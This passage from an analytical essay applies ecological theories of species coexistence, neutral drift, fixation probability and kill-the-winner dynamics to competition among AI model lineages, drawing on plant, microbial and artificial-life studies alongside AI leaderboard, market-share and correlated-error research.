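Equalizing slows a weaker lineage's decline but cannot reverse it without some stabilization. Suppose two lineages overlap completely, each would grow at a rate of 1 per month without competition, and lineage 1 has a 10 per cent advantage in average fitness. Lineage 1 takes about eight years to go from 1 per cent of the copies to 99 per cent. If lineage 2's developer narrows the gap to 1 per cent, the same shift takes about 77 years.

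For a company, 77 years may be practically forever. But lineage 2, like Hardin's less favoured depositor, would not recover from a setback such as a security scandal. The estimate also assumes a constant gap of 1 per cent, but a single strong release by either developer would change the gap.

Equalizing can make coexistence possible when some stabilization already exists. In the second case in the table, lineage 2 dies out because the fitness ratio of 1.35 exceeds the limit of 1.23. If its developer lowered the ratio to 1.2 without increasing the overlap, both lineages would persist.

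Field and laboratory measurements show that the balance between niche overlap and fitness differences can vary widely. *Chesson's coexistence theory* (Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump, 2018) reviews a study that tracked long-lived plants in five North American grasslands for 13 to 40 years. The average niche overlap was only 0.29, which by the condition above allows a fitness ratio of up to about 3.4, and the average ratio was 1.5. In another study, species of algae growing in chemostats were closely matched, with fitness ratios below 1.3 for all but one outlier. But their overlaps ranged from 0.65 to 1.1, and only about half of the species were expected to coexist.

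The more equal competitors were therefore in the weaker position. The settings may explain part of the difference, since a chemostat offers few niches, while the grassland study covered many years and places but only the most dominant plants.

### Removing the advantage of rarity

If stabilizing mechanisms keep a community diverse, removing them should make it lose diversity quickly. Levine and HilleRisLambers (2009) tested this in *The importance of niches for the maintenance of species diversity*, using ten species of annual plants that grow on serpentine, a rocky soil, in California.

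They first measured how many seeds each species produced, how many germinated and how many survived in the ground. They put these figures into a model in which every plant hindered its own species and the others equally, so being rare brought no benefit. Growth rates in the model differed between species by several orders of magnitude. Within 15 years, a single species, the sage *Salvia columbariae*, made up 99.9 per cent of the modelled community. A second method of calculation gave 29 years.

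The researchers then imposed the model's growth rates on real plants. They sowed every plot with 15 grams of seed per square metre, divided evenly among the ten species. In the control plots, they collected the seeds that the plants produced, allowed for those still dormant in the soil, and sowed the next generation in the resulting proportions. For the other plots, they calculated how much each species would have multiplied without any benefit from rarity and sowed the next generation in those proportions. They kept the total at 15 grams per square metre and changed only the proportions of the species.

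After two generations, diversity was about a third lower in the plots where rare species had no advantage. The researchers measured diversity with the Shannon index, which rises with the number of species and with how evenly they share the community. To check whether chance could explain the result, they simulated ten identical species 100,000 times, and the probability of a difference that large was below one in ten thousand. In a separate test, they varied how common each species was and found that species grew faster when they were rare.

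This is strong evidence that differences between species were keeping this community diverse. The experiment removed all of those differences at once, so it does not show which ones mattered. Two generations are too few to eliminate species, so the takeover by *Salvia* remains a projection. Diversity also fell in the control plots, which had started from an artificially even mixture.

### More than two competitors

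The condition involving ρ and the fitness ratio applies to two competitors, and most communities and markets have more. Song and colleagues argue that it probably has no simple extension to larger numbers. Chesson published a version for several species in 2018, but it is a test of whether a species can grow when rare. With more than two species, being able to grow when rare is neither necessary nor sufficient for all of them to coexist.

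Barabás and colleagues give an example with three species spaced evenly along a scale, such as body size, where the closest species compete most. Each species limits itself more than it limits either of the others, and none has an overall advantage. Even so, over some range of spacings, none of them can grow when rare. The middle species outcompetes either neighbour alone, but it can't enter a community where both are established, because the competition from the two adds up. Similarly, a mid-priced AI model might beat a cheap rival or an expensive one, but fail to enter a market that already has both.

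The test can also wrongly rule out coexistence. In a second example, three species coexist stably, but species 2 and 3 cannot live together without species 1. If an ecologist removes species 1 to run the test, one of the remaining two eliminates the other. If species 2 survives, species 1 cannot return, and the ecologist wrongly concludes that the three cannot coexist. In species-rich communities, removing one species often causes the loss of others. Running the test on 100 species would also require working out what happens in 100 different communities of 99, each about as hard to analyse as the original.

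Other criticisms concern the two quantities themselves. In the version for several species, *stabilization* is the average of the species' growth rates when rare, with each rate scaled by the species' sensitivity to competition. A species' *fitness difference* is how far its own scaled rate lies from that average. As Barabás and colleagues point out, two species with rates of 10 and 10 have the same average as two with rates of 21 and −1, but only the first pair coexists. High stabilization therefore doesn't guarantee coexistence, which also depends on the fitness differences.

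Small measurement errors can also greatly change a model's predictions. Barabás and colleagues calculated the growth rate of a third species in a model with two limiting factors. Changing one of the model's values from 1 to 1.001 gave a growth rate of 500, while making the same change to a neighbouring value instead gave −499.5, and no field study could tell these two cases apart.

Defenders of the theory accept much of this. *Updates on mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2018) lists general multispecies settings among the theory's major challenges. Average stabilization can still be informative, because a mechanism that hardly changes it but strongly changes fitness differences affects which species wins without helping them coexist. Song and colleagues note that researchers found this pattern in a trade-off between competing well and resisting predators. Barabás and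 colleagues would keep both terms as summaries of species' growth rates when rare, provided that nobody treats them as independent forces. Song and colleagues similarly treat them as combined effects of the underlying biology, and suggest using other mathematical tests of persistence alongside growth when rare.

For AI, the theory is therefore most useful for a pair of lineages, or for one lineage competing with a market that would stay much the same without it. Where there are dozens of lineages, there may also be fewer niches than products. *The dimensionality of plant–plant competition* analysed twelve plant communities around the world and found that species divided up their environment in far fewer separate ways than there were species. Fifty AI models could likewise differ in only a few ways that affect which customers choose them.

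### Which differences between AI lineages stabilize?

Levine explained the two classes with examples from business in *Scientists Demonstrate Importance of Niche Differences in Biodiversity*, a 2009 UC Santa Barbara news release about the plant experiment. He compared niche differences to products for consumers with different tastes or incomes, and evenly matched competitors to airlines that offer the same route at the same price.

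As a practical test, a difference between AI lineages counts as stabilizing if it would help whichever lineage became rare, and as equalizing if it only reduces one lineage's handicap. The classification that follows is based on this reasoning, not on market data.

**Serving different tasks** stabilizes coexistence, as in the earlier case of hospitals and games studios that wanted different models. Each lineage's growth mainly uses up its own kind of work, so a lineage that shrinks still has customers its rival serves badly.

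**Buyers who avoid the dominant supplier** also stabilize coexistence. Suppose a tenth of customers refuse to buy from the market leader because they fear outages or price rises. If lineage 2 falls to 1 per cent of the copies, those customers still want it and give it far more work than its copies can handle. If lineage 1 shrinks instead, they turn to it. A boycott of one named company lacks this symmetry, because it protects the company's rivals but does not help the company if it becomes rare.

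**Shared hardware** equalizes competing lineages. If every developer can rent the same chips at the same price, a lineage whose owner once had better chips loses that advantage. But access to the same chips doesn't favor a rare lineage over a common one. It may even increase the overlap between their needs, because each new copy of one lineage raises the rent the other pays.

**Leaked methods** equalize rivals in a similar way. When the developer of a weaker lineage learns how a rival trains its models, or distils those models, the gap in quality or cost narrows. The weaker lineage then declines more slowly or catches up, but it doesn't gain a separate group of customers.

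Leaks can also harm a weaker lineage by making it more like its rival. Barabás and colleagues analysed two species that are identical except for a small difference in one trait, where competition weakens as the difference grows. The gap in competitive advantage is proportional to the difference, but stabilization is proportional to its square. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two lineages have a stabilization of 0.10, which exceeds their gap of 0.04, so both persist. If copying cuts the difference between them to a quarter, the gap falls to 0.01 but stabilization falls to about 0.006, and the weaker lineage is lost even though it is now more evenly matched with its rival.

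This is why a developer can rarely change either niche overlap or the fitness ratio without changing the other. When Song and colleagues derived both quantities from explicit models of consumers and their resources, changing one almost always changed the other, and whether the second change helped or hindered coexistence depended on the details of the model. An analyst who calls a price cut or a leak "equalizing" should therefore also check how it affects niche overlap.

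Most differences between lineages probably give one of them an advantage without helping them coexist. In a study of Californian annual plants that Barabás and colleagues describe, most single traits made a species a stronger or weaker competitor, but only complex combinations of traits stabilized coexistence. The study measured competition at one time and place, so it may have missed some stabilizing effects. By analogy, a lower price or a faster response usually makes an AI model better for nearly every customer. A lineage is more likely to have a niche when several traits fit together, such as small size, permission to run offline and training in a language that its rivals handle poorly.

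### A failed attempt to borrow the equations

In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) applied ecological ideas to forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. They found that ecological equations can fit a computing problem in outline and still fail to predict anything. They studied single networks, not lineages of AI systems.

Dipu and colleagues treated the skill that a network already had as the resident species and the new task as an invader. They made five small image-recognition tasks, each with two classes of picture, and trained networks on one task and then another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. If the network still performed the first task well after learning the second, the two tasks coexisted. For tests of competition between the network's internal features, they fixed the pass criteria before the runs. None of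 the ecological models met its criterion:

- Lotka–Volterra equations with fixed coefficients beat simpler baselines in none of 60 transitions between tasks. On data held back from the fitting, the typical R², a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, was −29.2.
- The researchers looked for short stretches of training in which the competition coefficients stayed stable and found none among 330.
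- They could identify resources of the kind that R* requires for only 1.9 per cent of the candidates they examined.
- Niche and fitness differences together accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and for 11 per cent on held-back data.

A simpler measure taken from the whole task worked much better. Before training on the new task, Dipu and colleagues measured how well the existing network already supported it. The better the support, the less the network later forgot, with a correlation of −0.79 across the 20 pairs. The three pairs that coexisted had the three highest scores. But this score adapts an earlier measure of how well skills transfer between tasks, so its success is not evidence for Lotka–Volterra or R*.

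The failure inside networks shows that things called residents and invaders don't necessarily have constant competition coefficients, which the condition involving ρ and the fitness ratio assumes. It isn't evidence that the same equations would fail for whole AI systems competing for users. But AI lineages could easily violate the assumption, since one release can change how strongly two models compete, as when 0.9 became 1.1 in the earlier example. Anyone who estimates the coefficients from several months of market data should therefore test whether they predict the following months better than a simple trend does.

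## What happens when rivals are nearly equal?

Narrowing the gap in average fitness between two lineages delays the loss of the weaker one. If the gap closes completely, neither lineage tends to replace the other, but nothing protects either from being lost. Their shares still change by chance, as when one happens to sign a large customer or loses one for reasons unrelated to quality. Biologists call this *drift*.

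### Hubbell's neutral theory

In his 2001 book *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography*, the ecologist Stephen Hubbell tried to explain whole communities by drift. His theory gives every individual the same chances of dying, reproducing and spreading, whatever its species. Species can still differ under this theory, but their differences don't affect which of them become common, as Matthews and Whittaker (2014) point out in *Neutral theory and the species abundance distribution*.

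Hubbell's model starts with a patch of forest that always holds the same number of trees. At each step, a randomly chosen tree dies. With probability m, a seedling from the surrounding region replaces it, and otherwise a randomly chosen tree in the patch supplies the replacement. A common species supplies more replacements but also has more deaths, so it has no tendency to grow or shrink. The wider region follows the same process, except that with a small probability v the replacement belongs to a new species.

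If no seedlings arrive from outside, a single species eventually fills the patch, because the numbers of all the others drift randomly to zero. Across the wider region, new species replace those that are lost. The balance depends on what Hubbell called the fundamental biodiversity number, θ. In the version of the model where every individual is replaced each generation, θ = 2Jv, where J is the number of individuals and v is the speciation rate, and the effective number of species settles at about 1 + θ. The number of species stays roughly constant, but which species are present keeps changing, and a species that becomes rare has no tendency to recover.

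### Evidence and objections

Hubbell tested the theory on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, using a count of every tree and shrub more than a centimetre thick in 50 hectares of forest. The species differed, but about three quarters shared a similar shade-tolerant niche, and he doubted that niche theory could explain why so many lived in the same way. His model also reproduced the forest's mix of a few common species and many rare ones. According to *The effect of microbial selection on the occurrence-abundance patterns of microbiomes*, neutral models often predict patterns in communities as different as this forest and the microbes living on a host.

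Later analyses of the same forest disagreed about how well the model fits. The main alternative was the lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Matthews and Whittaker describe one comparison in which the lognormal did better on eight of nine measures of fit. In another, abundances across the whole 50 hectares did not differ significantly from the neutral prediction, but those in smaller plots did. Even Hubbell accepted that the theory fails at fine scales, where adaptation to local conditions matters.

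Drift is also too slow to explain some changes. The ecologist Robert Ricklefs calculated that a European songbird species with 14.4 million individuals and a three-year generation time would take more than 86 million years to drift to extinction, far longer than species are thought to last. Versions of the model in which new species form gradually give more realistic lifetimes.

A good fit would prove little, because models with and without niches can predict similar abundances. In *Niche and neutral models predict asymptotically equivalent species abundance distributions* (2010), Chisholm and Pacala modelled species that were divided among separate niches and drifted within each one. With many species, the results closely resembled those of a model with no niches. Haegeman and Etienne replied in *Independent species in independent niches behave neutrally* that this was an artefact, since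 species in different niches did not affect one another. But Doncaster's *Ecological Equivalence* (2009) had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Once competitors settle into coexistence, each has a net growth rate of zero, so species with different ways of life can produce the same abundance patterns as identical ones.

The same problem arises with AI models. For about a year, *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-exposed servers that ran AI models with a program called Ollama. After a small model, SmolLM2, became the most common, thousands of rarer models remained in use. Both drift and niches could produce that pattern. A better test is whether a species grows faster when it is rare, because under neutrality a rare species does no better than a common one. The Californian plants in Levine and HilleRisLambers's experiment did grow faster when they were rare, which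 is inconsistent with neutrality.

### How often does a better variant take over?

Real rivals are rarely exactly equal, so the practical question is how large an advantage must be to outweigh chance. Population geneticists answer it with a simple haploid model, in which each copy has one parent. The population has a constant size N, and a single copy of a new variant appears that leaves on average a fraction s more successors than the others. The probability that its descendants eventually make up the whole population is approximately

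(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

If a new variant starts as one copy in a population of N and has a growth advantage of s, there is some probability that its descendants eventually replace all the other copies. If s is zero, that probability is 1/N, because each copy is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole future population. If N is large and s is small but positive, the probability is about 2s.

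| Advantage s | Chance of takeover, N = 1,000,000 | Chance of takeover, N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | effectively 0 | 0.41% |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50% |
| 0.001 | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

A variant with a 1 per cent advantage therefore disappears about 98 times in 100 in either population. Most of these losses happen early, when the variant has only a few copies. If the number of successors varies at random around its average (a Poisson distribution), an ordinary copy has a 36.8 per cent chance of leaving none, and a copy of the better variant has a 36.4 per cent chance. The advantage usually decides the outcome only once the variant is more numerous. In the large population, a variant that has reached 100 copies has an 86 per cent chance of taking over.

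A given advantage raises a variant's chance of taking over more in a larger population. A variant with a 1 per cent advantage is about 20,000 times as likely to take over as an equal variant among a million copies, but only four times as likely among 200. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the factor is 2,000 in the large population and 1.2 in the small one. In the small population, a variant that is 0.1 per cent worse also has nearly as good a chance as an equal one. As a rough rule, selection outweighs drift when the advantage, s, is well above 1/N, where N is the population size.

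### Copies or buyers?

For AI systems, N should be the number of separate decisions rather than the number of running copies. If a million users each choose the model for one copy, N is a million and tiny advantages matter. If 200 companies run 5,000 copies each and every company switches all its copies at once, there are still a million copies, but N is closer to 200.

The effective population is even smaller when some companies buy more than others. If companies copy one another's choices in proportion to how much each one buys, the effective population is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of purchases, the same formula as for the effective number of lineages. For example, if one company accounts for half of all purchases and 199 others share the rest equally, the effective population is about four.

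Two equally good lineages tend to coexist for longer when the effective population, N, is larger. If each starts with half the market, drift eliminates one after about 1.4N rounds of decisions on average. That is 1.4 million rounds when N is a million, about 280 when N is 200, and about six when N is four. With an effective population of four, companies that reviewed their choice once a year could lose one of the lineages within a decade.

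These calculations assume that buyers are poor judges of models. The advantage s measures how much more often buyers choose a model, not how much better it is. A large company might test two models thoroughly and always pick the one that is 1 per cent more accurate, in which case s is large and chance matters little. A million casual users might not notice the difference. Having few buyers therefore makes chance matter more only if their choices are noisy or they copy one another.

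When lineages are equal, diversity depends on new ones arriving. With 200 equal buyers and one decision in 100 going to an entirely new lineage, θ is 2 × 200 × 0.01 = 4 and the effective number of lineages settles at about 5. If training a new base model becomes so expensive that only one decision in 1,000 goes to a new lineage, the effective number falls to about 1.4, even if nobody builds a better model.

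### How close are the leading models?

The gaps between leading models have narrowed. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 per cent, and its advantage over the fiftieth shrank by 66 per cent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Their models are not all equal, since a 100-point lead on the usual Elo scale means that voters prefer the leader about 64 per cent of the time.

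Many leaderboard differences are too small to show reliably which system is better. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, recalculated rankings many times from random samples of each benchmark's tasks. On a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, two entries tied for first place with 79.2 per cent. Each came first in about 30 per cent of the samples, and the third-ranked entry came first in 26 per cent. Thirteen of the 173 entries shared the leading tier, and several entries shared it on 12 of the 14 benchmarks in the study.

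Each entry on that leaderboard combines a model with the software that runs it, so these ties do not always involve rival lineages. Both joint leaders used Claude 4.5 Opus, as did one of the three entries tied for fifth place.

Newer tests do compare separate families. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 9.7. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests computer-using agents in situations where they conflict, seven of the ten models were in the leading group, and no two of those from different companies differed significantly. Its significance threshold was strict because it made 45 comparisons, and a strict threshold makes ties more likely.

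A statistical tie means only that the test did not detect a difference. Under strong selection, an advantage too small for a 500-task benchmark to detect can still decide which lineage survives. Models that tie on average can also have different strengths. Opus 5.5 did better than Astra on 53 of the 100 engineering tasks and worse on 41, so a customer with particular work might prefer either one. Only the top two models tied, and Opus 5.5 beat Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points.

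Raman and colleagues found lasting differences of this kind. They compared 13 developers in eight categories of question, allowing for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty. In 29 of the 104 combinations, the developer was relatively strong in every quarter or relatively weak in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than expected from its overall standing. But developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement at later releases. Specialization increased at first but has weakened overall. If these trends continue, rivals will become more equal and lose some of the differences that help them coexist.

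### Do users choose or copy?

Neutral theory fits best if users treat leading models as interchangeable, but purchasing data suggest that many do not. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Applications commonly used several models at once, and some new releases mostly attracted new users while others took users from rivals. In a survey described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent of 170 active users had more than one AI assistant. They may use different models for different jobs, or they may be trying out models that seem much the same.

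Price appears to have a weak effect. In *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, a model that cost 10 per cent less had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage. If customers saw the models as identical, the cheapest would take nearly all the traffic. But this figure compares different models, and the cheaper ones are often less capable, so it does not show what would happen if one company cut its price.

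Users could also copy one another. Evans (2011), in *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models*, describes a model with equally good options, in which each person either copies the choice of someone picked at random or, at a rate μ, invents something new. An earlier formula predicts that a list of the y most popular options gains y√μ new entries at each update, so a top ten gains two if 4 per cent of choices are inventions. Evans found this formula reasonably accurate when everyone chooses afresh at the same time, but not when people change their choices one by one, as AI customers mostly do.

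Hahn and Bentley applied the idea to baby names. They found that random copying could explain how popularity was distributed among the 1,000 most common American names in each decade of the twentieth century, as *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) recounts. *Random copying in space* (2011) notes that the support for random copying comes mostly from matching distributions, which is also the weakness of the forest evidence. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026), a study of popes' names, uses a more demanding method. It adds a parameter that is above 1 if people favour popular choices more than they would under random copying, and below 1 if they avoid them.

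No published study appears to have run such a test on downloads or citations of AI models, so the available evidence is indirect. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads, likes or current popularity, which makes it easy to copy other users' choices. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) records the claim that popular models stay popular, but either copying or real quality would have that effect.

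Some evidence counts against pure random copying. *Learning From the Best* (2026) predicted the popularity of Hugging Face models from features such as their documentation. Its best method scored 0.861 for downloads, so it would rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86 per cent of the time. If people copied at random, a model's features would predict nothing. However, some of the features could be effects of popularity, since developers may write better documentation for models that are already popular.

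Downloads are also a poor record of people's decisions. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes a disproportionate number of downloads of pre-2023 models to outdated software that keeps loading them automatically. These downloads don't reflect anyone choosing a model or copying someone else's choice, so a random-copying test on raw downloads would partly measure the continued use of old software. Dated records of the models each buyer adopted and dropped would allow a better test, but companies rarely publish them.

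## Does a dominant lineage attract its own enemies?

Drift does not help a lineage that has become rare, but enemies could if they concentrate on the most common lineage. Biologists have worked out this idea in most detail for bacteria and phages, the viruses that kill them.

### Kill the winner

Frede Thingstad, a microbiologist at the University of Bergen, proposed an explanation for the variety of bacteria in the sea that microbiologists call *kill the winner*. Many strains compete for one limiting nutrient, and each strain has a virus that infects no other. The virus enters a cell, multiplies and bursts it, releasing new viruses. If a millilitre of water contains B cells and V viruses, the number of viruses changes at the rate

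dV/dt = βφBV − mV

Here φ is the adsorption rate, which measures how readily viruses find and infect cells. The burst size β is the number of new viruses from each infected cell, and m is the rate at which viruses decay. Virus numbers hold steady when the two terms are equal. V then cancels, which leaves

B* = m/(βφ)

With m = 0.5 per day, β = 50 and φ = 10⁻⁸ millilitres per day, B* is one million cells per millilitre.

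The strain's own growth rate does not appear in the formula. The viruses multiply and kill more cells when there are more than a million, and dwindle when there are fewer, letting the cells recover. A strain that divides faster supports more viruses but does not become more numerous. Suppose that, after allowing for competition over the nutrient, a fast strain grows at 1 per day and a slow one at 0.6. Both settle at a million cells, but the fast strain's virus reaches 100 million particles per millilitre and the slow strain's reaches 60 million.

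Viruses that each attack one strain change the outcome of competition for a nutrient. Without viruses, the strain with the lowest R* draws the nutrient down until its rivals starve. A virus keeps that strain's numbers down, which leaves nutrient that can feed slower strains. Enough nutrient for ten million cells can then support ten strains of a million each. Each specialist virus acts as an extra limiting factor, so the number of strains can exceed the number of nutrients.

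Thingstad, Pree and colleagues (2015) explain in *What difference does it make if viruses are strain-, rather than species-specific?* that a strain persists only if its growth on the remaining nutrient covers its losses from causes other than viruses. They also point out that viruses often infect particular strains rather than whole species, so a species with many strains can dominate the community even though a virus limits each strain. By analogy, attackers might keep every fine-tuned version of an AI model uncommon while the family as a whole dominated.

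The formula also leaves out chance. In *Coevolution Maintains Diversity in the Stochastic "Kill the Winner" Model*, Xue and Goldenfeld (2017) simulated ten strains and their ten viruses as individuals, starting from the steady state. Random fluctuations eliminated one strain after another, and each lost strain's virus then died out for lack of hosts, until every strain was gone. When strains and viruses could mutate into neighbouring types, the community still collapsed at low mutation rates, different strains took turns dominating at intermediate rates, and all of them persisted at high rates. Enemies may therefore preserve variety only if new variants keep appearing.

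### Tests in flasks, seawater and compost

In *The impact of phage and phage resistance on microbial community dynamics*, Alseth, Custodio and colleagues (2024) grew four species of bacteria together for ten days. Without a phage, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* took over, and the other three species were extinct or nearly so by the end. With a phage that attacked only *Pseudomonas*, nearly all the cultures kept all four species, but *Acinetobacter baumannii*, which had no enemy of its own, became dominant instead. *Pseudomonas* did not recover even after the phage had died out.

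Kill the winner works best if fast growth makes a strain more vulnerable. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this in six shipboard experiments, reported in *Trade-Offs between Competitive Ability and Resistance to Top-Down Control in Marine Microbes*. They diluted seawater to reduce its viruses and protists, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, then followed the bacteria for twelve hours. In all six experiments, the types that grew fastest without enemies were the least resistant to viruses and protists combined. Reducing both enemies left fewer types of bacteria and a less even mixture. Reducing protists alone also left fewer types but did not significantly affect evenness, perhaps because protists are less selective than viruses.

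The clearest negative result comes from twenty compost communities that fed on paper for 48 weeks, which Meijer, Skiadas and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities*. A previously unknown phage broke out in eight of them, and at its peak it made up 74 per cent of the DNA fragments in a sample. Yet the mix of bacteria changed no more than it did over similar periods in communities without an outbreak. The researchers have only weak evidence about which bacterium the phage infects, so they can't say how much it harmed its host.

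Other field evidence is also mixed. According to *Lytic/Lysogenic Transition as a Life-History Switch*, viruses accounted for 25 to 100 per cent of the net deaths in some algal blooms off Norway, while the dominant bacteria and viruses off California stayed the same. *The Impact of Resource Availability on Bacterial Resistance to Phages in Soil* found that a phage cut bacterial numbers about tenfold in soil with added nutrients and had no net effect in soil without them. A 2024 review, *Critically evaluating the relative importance of phage in shaping microbial community composition*, concludes that over ecological timescales phages more often follow changes in a community than drive them, though they do affect the diversity of strains within a species, where Thingstad and colleagues now expect the effect.

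### The Red Queen

A host can escape its virus by evolving resistance, and the virus can then evolve to overcome that resistance. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen suggested that a species must keep evolving just to hold its place, because its competitors and enemies are evolving too. He named the idea after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay where she is. Biologists now call continuing rounds of adaptation and counter-adaptation *Red Queen dynamics*.

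Thingstad and colleagues describe how such a race could build up diversity in a chemostat. A virus makes the original strain scarce, which leaves nutrient unused. A resistant mutant then grows on that nutrient, even if resistance slows its growth, and becomes abundant. This makes it a target for a mutant virus, which reduces its numbers and frees nutrient for another resistant strain. Each round adds a strain and leaves less free nutrient, so the race slows until a new resistant strain is too scarce to support a virus.

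In an opinion article, *The Zoetrope effect in phage evolution*, Rodriguez-Valera and Martin-Cuadrado (2026) argue that constant races between phages and bacteria are the exception. They cite a phage from human faeces about 1,300 years old that is 97.7 per cent identical to phages in people's guts today. They also note that in simple laboratory cultures, bacteria often become resistant and the phage never catches up. These are selected examples, and other records do show turnover. *Metagenomic time series reveals a Western English Channel viral community* found gradual changes in viral populations that fit Red Queen dynamics, though the changes were slower than those off California.

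### Parasites in Tierra

Enemies can also evolve from the lineage they exploit. The biologist Tom Ray saw this happen in Tierra, a simulated computer he wrote in 1990. *The artificial life lesson*, a software company's blog post based partly on an interview with him, describes the experiment.

Tierra's programs were written in a language of about thirty instructions, which Ray chose so that a program would usually still run after a random change. He started it with a single program, eighty instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. A scheduler gave every program slices of processor time, and a "reaper" deleted programs when memory filled up. Tierra began with no enemies, unlike the game Core War, in which people write programs to destroy each other.

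Copying errors soon produced shorter programs, the first of several kinds that Ray had not written. Parasites then appeared that had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used a neighbour's instead. Some hosts evolved resistance, and hyper-parasites evolved that fed on the parasites. Programs that could reproduce only in groups appeared later, as did cheaters that exploited the groups.

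One ancestor thus gave rise to several survival strategies, most of which depended on other programs. Ray reported that parasites made these communities more diverse. A plausible reason is that a parasite does well only while it has plenty of suitable hosts, so resistant programs gain as vulnerable ones become common. But Tierra allowed any program to run its neighbours' code, which made parasitism easy to evolve.

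A developer that distils a leading AI model partly resembles these parasites. It saves part of the cost of training by using another lineage's work, and it can take some of that lineage's customers. It also depends on the leader for new improvements to copy. However, Ray's parasites could not reproduce without a host, whereas the distilled model keeps working if its teacher disappears.

### Do rival AI models fail together?

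Enemies can protect rare AI lineages only if the dominant lineage's rivals usually don't share its weaknesses. Otherwise, an attacker who learns to exploit the dominant lineage can use the same attack on its rivals.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models that shared neither. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent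 of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Guessing is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key would lead unrelated models, and people, to agree. The similarity among accurate models is more worrying, because the leading lineages are the most likely to compete for the same customers.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each of twenty firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen applicants independently. Some agreement is desirable, since any competent judge should rate a poor candidate low. But if the models underrate an applicant in the same way, few firms are likely to interview that person.

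Copies of one model provide even less variety. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how closely the errors of agents running the same model matched, and found an average correlation of 0.68. For N forecasters whose errors have an average correlation ρ, the number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Ten honest agents trading in a simulated market were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

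*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, three models with a correlation of 0.78 are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. This probably exaggerates how far the models share faults, because even two perfect forecasters who each give a coin toss a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will have identical errors whichever way it lands. The paper suggests that some of the correlation may come from answers that leaked into the models' training data, and the rest from overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures.

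These studies measure mistakes rather than security flaws, but researchers have also found attacks that work on models from several companies. Counting suppliers can therefore overstate diversity, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns. Shared errors are a reason to count models with similar behaviour as one lineage.

### The monoculture debate in software

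Security specialists borrowed the word *monoculture* from farming, where it means growing a single crop. In 2003 Dan Geer and several others argued that Microsoft's dominance exposed much of the world's computing to the same flaws. Critics replied that running a mix of systems costs more and makes each one harder to maintain.

An outage in July 2024 showed how much damage a fault in a widely used component can do. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand.

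The 2024 CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker. A faulty update to the company's security software reached computers quickly because CrowdStrike could update them centrally. Central updating also lets an AI developer close a security hole across millions of copies in hours. Uniform, centrally updated systems therefore spread both good and bad updates faster, and it isn't clear which effect is larger for AI. Developers can't centrally update the copies of an open-weight model that other people run, so old flaws may persist there.

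### When enemies help the leader

Kill the winner depends on specialist viruses. Suppose one virus infects the fast and slow strains from the earlier example equally easily. It multiplies until it kills the fast strain as quickly as that strain grows, at a rate of 1 per day. The slow strain then also dies at a rate of 1 per day but grows at only 0.6, so the virus helps to exclude it.

The fast strain can lose instead if it is easier to infect. If the virus infects the slow strain half as easily as the fast one, it kills the slow strain at a rate of only 0.5 per day, and the slow strain increases. On its own, the slow strain can support 120 million viruses per millilitre, enough to kill the fast strain at a rate of 1.2 per day. In both cases only one strain survives. Competition for the nutrient can allow the two to coexist, but Marantos, Mitarai and Sneppen found in *From kill the winner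 to eliminate the winner in open phage-bacteria systems* (2022) that this happens only in a narrow range of conditions. In their simulations of larger communities, diversity was highest when every virus attacked a single strain.

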